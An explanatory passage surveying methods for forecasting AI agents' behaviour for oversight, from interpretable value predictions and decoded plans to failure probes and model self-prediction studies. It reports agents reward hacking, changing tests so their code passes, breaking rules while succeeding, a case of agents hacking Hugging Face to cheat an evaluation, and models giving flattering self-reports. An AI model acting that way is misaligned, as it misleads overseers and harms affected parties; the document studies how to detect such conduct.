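The agent computes its values from the predictions, so any preference between two actions must come from differences in the predictions. If the combining function is a weighted sum, each feature's contribution to the preference is its weight times the difference in its prediction. Other functions need a further step to calculate each feature's contribution.

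Suppose the vacuum cleaner from earlier predicts x, the grams of dust it will collect, and y, the chance that its battery dies before it docks. It values each option at x × (1 − y). For docking now, x = 4 and y = 0, which gives 4. For continuing to sweep, x = 10 and y = 0.7, which gives 3. The robot prefers to dock by a margin of 1.

To divide this margin between dust and battery, Lin and colleagues use a method called *integrated gradients*. It averages the combining function's slope with respect to each prediction along a straight line from the rejected action's predictions to the chosen action's. The average slope here is 0.65 for dust and −7 for battery risk. Multiplying each slope by the difference between the two actions' predictions gives a contribution of 0.65 × (4 − 10) = −3.9 for dust and −7 × (0 − 0.7) = 4.9 for battery risk, which add up to 1. The contributions always add up to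 the full difference in value, because integrating the slopes along a path gives the function's total change.

Other divisions also add up to the same total. If we changed the dust prediction first and the battery prediction second, the contributions would be −1.8 and 2.8. An overseer can rely on the total but should be more careful about treating each part as a precise measure of importance.

When there are many features, Lin and colleagues show only the smallest set of positive contributions that outweighs all the negative ones. For the vacuum cleaner, that set contains only battery risk.

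### Results in three games

Lin and colleagues tested the design in two standard control problems and one strategy game, with ten training runs for each agent. In Lunar Lander, the agent fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. In Cart Pole, it pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright without leaving the track. In both, the ESP agents learned to perform as well as ordinary DQN agents with about the same amount of experience.

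The third game, Tug of War, runs on StarCraft II. Two players buy buildings that send units down a top and a bottom lane, and the first to destroy an enemy base wins. One ESP agent predicted 17 features, which covered the damage each type of unit would do to each base and how the game would end. It won nearly 100% of its games against the opponent it trained with. A network with the same structure, including the 17-number bottleneck, consistently failed to learn when the researchers did not train those numbers as predictions.

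Lin and colleagues checked the predictions against what happened when they ran the agents forward from test states. By the end of training, the errors were small in all three games. In Cart Pole, they started low and rose sharply before falling, because early agents always dropped the pole quickly, which made their futures easy to predict.

Many of the explanations made sense. In one Lunar Lander state, the craft was falling fast and rotating clockwise. The agent preferred its main engine to its left engine, which would have made the rotation worse. The predicted chance of a safe landing was enough to explain this preference.

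Two other explanations revealed a flaw in what the agent had learned. In one Cart Pole state, the cart was near the right edge and moving right. The agent preferred to push left, mainly because of the cart's position. Lin and colleagues then tested the mirror image, with the cart near the left edge and moving left. The agent still preferred to push left, toward the edge, but now mainly because of the pole's angle. It had not learned how much the left edge mattered, presumably because it had rarely been there in training.

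In Tug of War, the 17-feature agent faced an unfamiliar opponent that was attacking heavily in the bottom lane. It had enough resources to defend but bought only one building there and lost the game. The explanation showed that the predictions favoured a stronger defence of the bottom lane, but that the damage the agent expected to do later in the top lane outweighed this. The agent had probably never lost to such an attack in training.

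In both cases, the explanation correctly accounted for the choice, and the researchers saw the mistake because they knew what a good choice would have been. They did not measure how often people would notice such flaws.

### Faithful to the choice or true of the future

An explanation can be *faithful*, meaning it shows what led to the choice, even if its predictions are false. An overseer needs faithful explanations for debugging, because a false prediction that drives the agent's choices is what needs fixing. For a warning, the prediction has to be true, and building it into the agent doesn't make it true. But a separate demon trained on the same Tug of War games would have had no more experience of the unfamiliar attack than the agent did.

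*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) describes a method that learns a *belief map* alongside an agent's action values. The map contains the expected discounted number of future visits to each state. Each entry is a general value function whose cumulant is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The map and the action values both start at zero and receive matching updates, so multiplying each entry by the reward in its state and adding up the results gives exactly the agent's action value at every point in training. With neural networks, this holds only approximately.

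Yau and colleagues applied this to two blackjack agents, one of them trained on a small, fixed set of experience. That agent's map exaggerated the chance of going bust on another card, so the agent stopped drawing too early. Although the map predicted the game poorly, it correctly showed why the agent played so cautiously.

They also prove that action values alone are not enough to recover such a map later. In their example, two routes lead to the same total reward of 2, so the value of the starting state doesn't show which route the agent expects to take. But an overseer may also be able to run the agent and see which route it takes, or examine its activations, which might show the route in advance.

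### The case for readable targets

There is a general argument that any agent that pursues a goal must contain information about that goal. To pick actions that lead to a particular outcome, the agent needs something that distinguishes them from actions that don't. For example, a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees must contain the number 20 in some form to switch correctly between heating and cooling. This *internal target information* exists before the outcome is reached, so an overseer who could find and interpret it would learn what the agent was aiming for while there was still time to intervene. Proponents of the argument expect finding and interpreting it to be extremely hard in neural networks.

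The information very likely exists, but an overseer can't infer much from that about where it is or what form it takes. A programmed thermostat stores its target as one labelled number, whereas a network's goal could be spread over thousands of weights that each favour certain reactions in certain situations. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) also objects that a probe for goals depends on prior assumptions about what the internal states mean.

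A theorem about a related kind of information is more precise. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each made up of up to n steps in sequence. Its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They recover the probability P of any transition by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observing which one it pursues. A competent agent tends to go for the likelier one, so its choices carry information about the probabilities. The error in the recovered probability is at most

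√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If n = 51 and δ = 0, the error in the estimated probability of a transition is at most 0.1 when the true probability is 0.5. When the true probability is 0.01, the limit is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. The agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions without learning that the rare transition is possible, and rare transitions include many of the accidents an overseer worries about. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have a world model.

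The theorem assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment. Both results support the idea that capable agents carry a lot of information about the consequences of their actions. But they recover the agent's model of the world and not its goals, and Richens and colleagues note that their proof does not show that the agent uses this model to plan.

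### Plans decoded from networks

Experiments on game-playing networks give more direct evidence about plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether DRC's activations contain plans. For each square of a Sokoban board, the researchers trained simple probes to predict from which direction the agent would next enter the square, if it ever did, and in which direction it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before moving.

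Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses these routes by building levels with a short way and a long way to the same result, then editing the activations to mark the short way as unused. The best edits made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random edits of a similar size in the same layer succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. This is good evidence that DRC's activations contain plans, although Bush and colleagues' agent had ten times as many training steps as the one in the prediction study.

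In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) showed that an overseer may not need a probe. They inspected all 96 channels of a DRC network, each of which holds one number per square, and found 59 that directly mark where the agent or a box will go. Some predict movements up to about ten steps ahead, and others predict later ones. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. They found the same kind of structure in four more networks.

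An overseer could compare the path in these plans with a map of hazards. In Sokoban, the overseer would check whether any marked square is the blue one. None of these studies tested this comparison, and DRC's design makes it unusually easy because the network has a set of activations for each square of the board.

Plans are harder to read from a language model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model, navigate grids, and trained decoders to predict its moves from its activations. The best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. For five moves in a row, the best result was 7.3%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Activations from just before the model wrote out its reasoning were better for predicting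 long sequences, while those from just after were better for predicting the next move. An overseer who wants a long lead time might therefore do better to read the earlier activations.

Even a correctly decoded plan may not be what the agent does. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program whose network can choose moves without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that a simple probe of this network could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy on a set of puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, although this varies greatly with the position.

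Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked at puzzles where the network's middle layers favour the winning move but the network outputs a different one. They found 8,648 of these, compared with 23,601 that the network solved under the same selection rules. In the unsolved puzzles, a probe could decode a later move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved ones. The last layers had switched to a safer-looking move. When the researchers edited the activations to reduce this preference for safety, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed.

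An overseer reading the middle layers would have forecast a sacrifice or a checkmate that the network did not play. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's estimate of its winning chances was also higher after the correct move than after the one it chose. It could choose a move with a lower estimate because a separate output picks the move. An ESP agent can't do this, since it always takes the action with the highest value computed from its predictions.

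## Forecasting failure in language-model agents

A language-model agent works from a text that can run to tens of thousands of words. The text contains the agent's instructions, its reasoning, its *tool calls* (commands that other software carries out) and their results. The agent acts by adding to this text. The definition of a general value function still applies, but an overseer has to decide what counts as a step, where the outcome comes from, and how to reduce the long text to something a small predictor can use.

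### Steps, outcomes and running forecasts

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Research on agents mostly uses a larger unit as the step, although each token could be one. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as one action plus the response to it, such as a command and its output. The state is the task description and all the steps so far. At the end of the run, an automatic check gives a verdict, for example on whether the agent's code passes its tests.

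An overseer can then ask about failure the same way it asks about the household robot and its stove. The cumulant is 1 when a run ends in failure and 0 at every other step, and the predictor updates its estimate of the probability of failure after each step. PrefixGuard uses the fixed-horizon form, which is the probability that the run will fail within the next H steps.

The text grows with every step, but a small predictor usually needs an input of limited size. The monitor in *StopLoss* (2026) reads only the number of steps so far and the last three actions with their results. PrefixGuard uses a recurrent network, which keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it at each step. A probe reads the activations at the last token the agent wrote, because the model has already used the earlier text to compute them.

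Most of these systems use Monte Carlo methods instead of TD learning. They label each step of a finished run by how the run ended. StopLoss labels every part of a failed run "abort", and *Dream2Discern* (2026) trains a predictor for teams of agents on the same kind of label. PrefixGuard labels a step by whether the run failed within the next H steps. With all of these labels, a step from a failed run can count as a failure even if the agent had not yet done anything wrong.

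*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) uses TD learning to predict whether robots will succeed at their tasks. The robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. TD learning might also reduce the amount of data needed for agents that work with text, but two runs almost never produce the same text, so the predictor would have to recognise when different texts describe similar situations. Cheng and Weare's proof does not cover that case.

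### Before the model writes anything

Interest in activations has grown partly because visible reasoning is becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models can solve harder problems than before without writing out their reasoning.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's activations before it starts answering can predict if the answer will be right. They gave models maths and programming questions, recorded whether the answers were right, and trained probes on the activations at the end of each question. These were single questions rather than agent runs, so each probe made only one forecast per question.

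*AUROC* measures how well the probes predict failure. It is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For a small maths model that always output its most likely next token, a linear probe scored 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a predictor that used only the words in the question.

The linear probe did worse when a model reasoned for longer. GPT-OSS-20B has three reasoning settings, and the researchers predicted whether the most common of its five answers to a maths question would be right:

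| Reasoning setting | Questions answered correctly | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Words in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues take the 0.76 to mean that the information is still there at the high setting, but in a form that a linear probe can't read. Their other results give this less support. On a set of competition problems, the nonlinear probe was worse than the linear one at predicting the share of correct answers at all three settings. At the high setting, its predictions correlated at 0.11 with the true success rates, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe.

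The probe makes its forecast before the model starts reasoning, so the forecast is also likely to be weaker when the model reasons at length and has more opportunities to make or correct mistakes. An overseer could use such a forecast to decide whether to give a model a task, but would need further forecasts during the run to notice new problems.

### Stopping runs that will probably fail

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict during a run whether it would eventually fail, with a separate probe for each of the first six rounds. Three small language models, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, each completed 800 runs in each of two simulated environments. In TextCraft, an agent works out how to make an item from recipes, and in WebShop, it looks for a product that fits a request.

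In TextCraft, the probes for two of the models scored 0.86 and 0.81 after the first round. A predictor based on outward signs, such as error messages, text length and the probabilities the model gave its own words, was barely better than chance by then. It became useful around the third or fourth round, when more than a third of the runs had already finished. The probes sometimes needed more than one round too. In WebShop, the probe for one model scored 0.59 after the first round and 0.90 after the third.

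This is good evidence that activations contain information that simple outward signs don't. It is weaker evidence against predicting failure from transcripts in general, because the outward predictor was deliberately simple, and a network trained on the full text might have done better.

Ruan and colleagues then used the probes to save computation. Their *cascade* stops a run if the predicted risk is above a threshold in any of the six rounds. A run that would have succeeded has to pass all six checks, so the share of successful runs wrongly stopped can grow with each round. If two checks each wrongly stop 2% of successful runs, together they stop between 2% and 4%, depending on how many of the same runs they both stop. The researchers therefore set one limit on the share of successful runs that all six checks together could stop. They tried 46,656 ways of dividing this limit between the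 rounds and chose the one that saved the most tokens on separate validation data.

With a limit of 10% of successful runs, the cascade saved 25% to 60% of the tokens, depending on the model and environment, while the best single check saved 3% to 40%. With a limit of 5%, the cascade saved 14% to 45%.

Stricter limits require a lot of data to verify. Showing with 95% confidence that a cascade keeps at least 99% of successful runs requires at least 299 successful test runs, and 299 is enough only if the cascade stops none of them.

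### Hard tasks and failing runs

A predictor can get a high score without using any information about the run in progress. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the easier task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the harder one a risk of 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task, its AUROC is only 0.5, because it gives the same risk to the attempts that fail and the attempts that succeed.

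The researchers found the same problem in large collections of agent runs. More than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the usual score were between runs of different tasks or by different models. When they compared only runs of the same task by the same model, early forecasts were close to chance. They also trained linear probes on two models that had each attempted 500 software tasks ten times. These probes averaged about 0.51 within a task during the first ten turns. For one of the models, the data were enough to rule out a score above about 0.55.

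Ruan and colleagues tested each probe only on tasks that were not in its training data, so a probe could not score well by memorising particular tasks. It could still learn what hard tasks look like in general. The probes' scores of 0.86 and 0.81 may therefore partly measure task difficulty, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest.

Differences between the agents may also explain some of the disagreement. In one collection with 17 models, a predictor that read the transcripts scored 0.83 within a task for the weakest model, but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Ruan and colleagues used small models, whose failures may be easier to predict. If this pattern holds, forecasting failure will become harder as agents improve.

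The forecasts improved later in a run. In coding runs of at least ten turns by older Llama models, the score within a task rose from 0.51 after the first turn to 0.60 after the tenth. An overseer could keep the forecast made before the run as a measure of the task's difficulty and track how far later forecasts move from it. In the first few turns, much of that movement would probably be noise.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

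If a run has gone wrong, an overseer also needs to know where. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the mistake in the activations of small language models as they read transcripts of failed runs by teams of agents. It did not use activations from the agents that had made the mistakes. People had marked the earliest mistake that led to each failure. A linear probe scored every step in a transcript, and the highest-scoring step was its answer.

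On short transcripts, averaging about nine steps, a probe of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found the right step 47.6% of the time. When the researchers asked the same model in words, the best of three methods found it 14.3% of the time. On longer transcripts, averaging 29 steps, the figures were 28.6% and 7.1%. All the scores on the longer transcripts are multiples of 1/28, so that test set probably had only 28 transcripts.

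Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have the information but fail to express it. To support this, they gave the parts of each network that tend to focus on the failing step more influence on the answer. This raised the same Qwen model's accuracy on the short transcripts from 14.3% to 30.2%. But the probes were trained on marked examples, which could explain some of their advantage over a model that was simply asked. Much larger models without such training did better than any of the small-model probes. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of the short transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39.3% of the long ones.

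This is diagnosis rather than forecasting, because every run had already failed. The design could be adapted for live use, since these models' activations at one step can't depend on later steps. But in live use, the outcome of the run would be unknown. The probe was trained only on failed runs, so the results don't show how often it would raise a false alarm in a successful one.

### Warnings from transcripts

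An overseer often can't see an agent's activations, for example when another company runs the model. PrefixGuard needs only the transcript. It turns each step into a record of the action, the tool and the result, counts the words in that record, and assigns the step to one of 16 or 32 learned categories. A recurrent network then updates the predicted risk of failure. Assigning the categories slightly reduced accuracy, but it let the researchers build a small map of the situations a run passes through, which a person can inspect.

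Huang and colleagues tested PrefixGuard on four sets of agent tasks, which included web browsing, customer service and work in a command-line terminal. They set its alarm to go off in about 10% of successful runs. Averaged over horizons, it went off in 56% to 93% of failed runs, depending on the task set. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model that judged the transcripts without being trained to do so, ranked the risks much less accurately than PrefixGuard.

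PrefixGuard did not measure how well its forecasts work on new tasks or new agents. Some of its success may therefore come from recognising hard tasks, and its forecasts might be less accurate for a new agent.

### Success by forbidden means

All these forecasts are about failure at the task, but an overseer also has to worry about agents that succeed in ways they shouldn't. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies as what monitoring should detect. Of these, a forecast of task failure covers at most the mistakes that affect the result.

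Huang and colleagues measured the difference in 359 customer-service runs for a simulated shop. They checked five rules, such as whether an order's status allowed changes and whether a refund went to a permitted account.

| | No violation found | Broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 244 | 21 |
| Failed | 75 | 19 |

A perfect forecast of failure would flag all 94 failed runs, but it would miss 21 of the 40 runs in which the agent broke a rule. In five of those 21, the shop's software never rejected the forbidden action. The true number of violations may be higher, because the researchers chose the rules by looking at failed runs and could easily have missed rules that agents break mainly when they succeed.

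Cheating makes the problem worse because it can raise an agent's chance of success. In the cybersecurity tests described in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a model has to find a hidden string of characters. AISI counts it as cheating if the model goes outside the task's scope or does something the rules prohibit. A model that cheats may still find the string, and a predictor trained on the result would learn to associate cheating with success.

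Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a serious case outside a test environment, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, found a signal in models' activations that accompanies *reward hacking*, or getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. It built probes that detect this signal in real time. The probes address the overseer's concern more directly than a failure score does, but they detect cheating as it happens rather than predicting it.

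### From one score to several questions

A question bank could forecast misconduct separately from failure. For a coding agent, it might include the following questions, all about the agent's present policy:

| Question | Cumulant | When the count ends |
|---|---|---|
| Will the run fail? | 1 on a failed ending | When the run ends |
| Will it use a tool without permission? | 1 on the first such use | At that use, or when the run ends |
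| Will it change the tests that check its work? | 1 on the first such change | At that change, or when the run ends |
| How much more will the run cost? | Cost of each step | When the run ends |
| How much reward hacking is likely over the next ten steps or so? | Score from a reward-hacking detector | Continuation of 0.9 until the run ends, then 0 |

Suppose the agent can't fix a bug, and its predicted chance of failure is 0.7. It then opens the file that contains the tests. If agents that do this often change the tests so that their code passes, the predicted chance of failure might drop to 0.2. An overseer who saw only this number would think the run was going well. If the overseer also saw the predicted chance of a change to the tests rise to 0.6, they would have a reason to inspect the run.

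The last question in the table uses another predictor's output as its signal, as some of Horde's demons do, so it will miss any kind of cheating that the detector misses.

PrefixGuard comes closest to a bank among these systems. Huang and colleagues trained it to forecast failure at six horizons, and they combined one of its maps with a rule that the agent should look something up between any two changes it makes. In one situation on the map, the chance of failure within three steps was 0.10 if the agent was following the rule and 0.31 if it had broken it, so knowing whether the agent had broken the rule improved the forecast. But every forecast was about failure, and the system checked whether the agent had already broken the rule, not whether it was about to.

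Answering extra questions would take little computation if they all used the same activations. One of the models that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues probed has 2,048 activations per token in each layer, so a thousand linear probes would need about two million multiplications per step. A language model typically needs billions for every token. The same study found that activations can be used to answer quite different questions, such as how long the run has been so far and which software project the agent is working on. They may not contain the information needed to answer a question about misconduct.

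Labelling is likely to take more work. Automatic checks already detect whether a run failed, but somebody has to define what counts as an unauthorised action and find examples of it. Serious violations may be very rare, and none of the results here test whether TD learning's advantage with rare events extends to language-model agents.

What-if questions are harder, because one action can contain many tokens. If another policy gives each token in a 50-token command a probability 5% higher than the agent does, the importance ratio for the whole command is about 11. Larger differences make the ratio unusable. An overseer might do better to copy the transcript and files at that point and let the other policy continue in a sandbox. Several continuations would give a direct estimate, but each would require running the agent again.

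## Asking a model to predict its own behaviour

The easiest question bank to build for a language-model agent is a list of questions in plain words. Before a run, an overseer could ask a coding agent, "Out of 100 tasks like this one, in how many would you change the tests that check your work?" This requires no logs, training or access to activations, and adding a question means writing one more sentence. It would be most useful for situations too rare or expensive to test, because the overseer has little other evidence about them.

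### What an outsider could have predicted

A model can predict its own behaviour correctly without using any information specific to itself. Suppose a model correctly forecasts that it would refuse 99 out of 100 requests to explain how to build a bomb. Anyone who has used a few chatbots could have made the same forecast.

Philosophers use the term *privileged access* for the special way people know their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people notice without watching their own behaviour. It also describes a language model that, after writing a sentence, could correctly report its temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. A different model did just as well when it saw the same prompt and sentence, so the text alone was enough to work out the answer, even though the first model's report had looked like privileged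 access.

A self-prediction is therefore evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than one an outsider could make from the same information. This matters for oversight because an overseer mostly wants to know how one agent differs from others. If a faulty update has made an agent careless with other people's files, a forecast based on how AI assistants usually behave will falsely reassure the overseer.

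A very simple outside predictor can sometimes do better than an agent's own stated confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested whether the confidence two small agents stated at each step of simulated household tasks predicted their eventual success. Among attempts at the same task, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.65 for both agents, where 0.5 is guessing. The number of steps taken so far scored 0.75 for one agent and 0.68 for the other. At the first step, when every attempt has the same step count, stated confidence scored 0.53 and 0.40.

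### Predicted and measured rates

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a much larger test with nine behavioural evaluations, including ones for demographic bias, lying under pressure, reward hacking and breaking an airline's rules as a customer-service agent. They compared twelve models: six small or medium-sized ones, and three frontier models that each counted twice, once with reasoning off and once with a little reasoning.

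Each evaluation has a set of conditions. In the test of *sycophancy*, or giving in to the user, each condition is an academic subject. The model answers 20 questions on the subject, and the user then insists that a different option is right. The measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict this rate for each subject.

They scored the predictions mainly by their correlation with the measured rates, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in line and 0 if they are unrelated. For example, if a model gives in on 10%, 30% and 50% of questions in three subjects and predicts 0%, 5% and 10%, the correlation is 1 even though the predictions are too low. A model that predicts the same rate everywhere scores 0.

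| What the predictor was given | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | An outsider's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (average of other models' reports about themselves) |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | not tested | 0.28 (a separate model with the same record) |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (average of other models' predictions about themselves) |

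More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself instead of asking a general question did not. With the exact items, the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance.

The 0.35 is a slightly unfair comparison, because averaging several noisy predictions usually makes them more accurate. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers with the behaviour of one model at a time. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. If the answers had come from self-knowledge, the first figure should have been clearly higher than the second.

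These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, since no model would have anything distinctive to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliably measurable variation was specific to each model. The share was about 4% in a test of factual knowledge, where the models mostly found the same subjects hard, but up to about 97% in the airline evaluations.

The airline tasks therefore left the most room for self-knowledge. When the models saw how each task began, their predictions of their own rule-breaking correlated at 0.11 with what they did. This was better than the general question (−0.09) but worse than the average of other models' self-predictions (0.24). The airline results are weak evidence in either direction, because each correlation covers only seven conditions per model and the models had to predict a long conversation from its opening.

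The best predictor of a model's behaviour was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which correlated with it at 0.53. Adding the model's self-reports based on a description gave no detectable improvement, while adding its predictions from the exact items gave a small one. An overseer can use the average only after testing other models in the same situations, so it doesn't help with situations that nobody can test.

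### First-person answers are more flattering

Asking a model about itself did affect how high its predictions were. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the predicted rate was 15 percentage points lower for the model itself than for AI agents in general. With the exact items, the gap was 9 points. In the knowledge test, where a high score is good, the prediction was higher for the model itself.

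In a further experiment with the six smaller models, Blandfort and Pawar changed only the subject of the question. When they asked what "you" would do, 72% of the answers were exactly 0, compared with 49% when they asked what AI agents in general would do. The replies suggest that this is because models tend to answer the question about "you" with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", and the general question with an estimate of frequency. If the answers are all 0, they can't be used to decide which situation is the most dangerous.

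The models might have known their true rates and not admitted them. To check, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a technique from surveys on embarrassing subjects. The model reports how many behaviours on a list it would engage in, but not which ones. Comparing the totals for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gives an estimate of its rate. On four evaluations, these estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with the measured rates. Reluctance to admit a particular behaviour is therefore unlikely to be the main problem, but the experiment can't rule out deliberate deception, because an agent trying to mislead its overseer could also give a false total.

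### Larger models and extra training

Larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the correlations for self-reports were 0.02 higher for the frontier models than for the smaller models (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17). With the exact items, the correlations were 0.36 for the frontier models and 0.32 for the smaller ones. The frontier models also predicted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own, so any improvement probably came from knowing more about AI assistants in general.

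Scale may still have an effect. Across all twelve entries, models with more factual knowledge tended to give more accurate self-reports, but the trend was not statistically significant (correlation 0.48, p ≈ 0.12). A study with more models might confirm it.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own answers to yes-or-no questions. The models learned to predict how often they would answer "yes" to a given kind of question. The researchers then measured how well each model could predict its *acquiescence gap* on kinds of question not in its training. This gap is how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when the endorsing answer is "yes" than when it is "no".

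All four models predicted the gap better after training. The correlation between the predicted and actual gap rose from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek. But the training also changed the gap itself, by 0.27 for Llama and 0.05 for Gemma. The trained Qwen's predictions matched its behaviour before training (0.95) better than its behaviour after it (0.85), while Llama's matched its new behaviour (0.93) better than its old behaviour (0.74).

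Training a model to describe itself can change its behaviour, so an overseer has to measure that behaviour again afterwards. If it has changed, the overseer can train the model on the new measurements, but this may change the behaviour once more. The process ends only if each round changes the model less than the last.

The improvement was also narrow, as none of the training produced a consistent gain across the other evaluations. After training, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports on demographic bias and its actual behaviour rose by 0.41, but part of that gain had nothing to do with self-knowledge. Gemma had become more typical, so the average behaviour of other models also predicted it better, by 0.12.

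### Models that beat outsiders

The strongest evidence for privileged access comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They showed a model a prompt and asked it to predict, without reasoning first, a property of the response it would give, such as the second character. They then ran the model on the prompt alone to check the prediction.

They trained Llama 3.1 70B on tens of thousands of such questions about its own behaviour, then trained GPT-4o on the same kind of data about Llama. On new types of prompt, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, with 49.4% accuracy against 36.6%, so Llama's advantage in the first test can't simply come from being the more capable model. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour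 didn't close the gap, since its accuracy stopped improving after about 10,000.

Binder and colleagues next changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict itself by *self-simulation*, internally computing the answer it would give and then working out the property it was asked to predict.

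In reply, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that tests of a model's privileged access to itself need to compare it with a closely similar model. They gave 21 openly available models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured which sentence each model assigned a higher probability, and also asked it which was better. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-twin, such as the same kind of model trained from a different random starting point. Instead, a model's answers tended to match the probabilities of similar models, with no extra advantage for its own.

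GPT-4o and Llama are not near-twins. Llama may have predicted itself better because the same habits affect both its answers and its guesses about those answers, while GPT-4o had to learn those habits from examples. Similarity could also explain why GPT-4o's self-predictions changed along with its behaviour, because the changed model resembles itself more than it resembles its earlier version. Song and colleagues did not refute the original result, though, because they tested different tasks and did not train their models in self-prediction. A more direct test would train a model's near-twin to predict that model's behaviour.

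An overseer might not mind if similarity is the whole explanation, because a near-twin could then answer the questions in the agent's place, and the agent could not influence the answers.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models with no training in self-prediction still did better on tasks about their own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021). Their benchmark has four tasks. In two of them, a model predicts a particular word in its response, or the side it will take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. In the other two, it identifies which version of a question led to a given answer, or writes clues to help another copy of itself guess a secret word. The other models had not been trained on the model they were predicting, and the comparison did not control for similarity between models, so this is weaker evidence of privileged access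 than Binder and colleagues' experiment.

In the dilemma task, GPT-5.2's prediction of what it would choose after reasoning was closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answer to the dilemma was. Naphade and colleagues studied a smaller model to find out why. Asking this model for a prediction made it spread its attention over more of the text, which they think leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the improvement may come from reading the dilemma more carefully rather than from self-knowledge.

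Related experiments test whether models can detect their own internal states, though not whether they can forecast their behaviour. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) ran a similar test on four openly available models but added cases where only the prompt pushed the model toward the concept. The models often reported these as changes to their activations, so they may detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

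### Helping a model report a hidden behaviour

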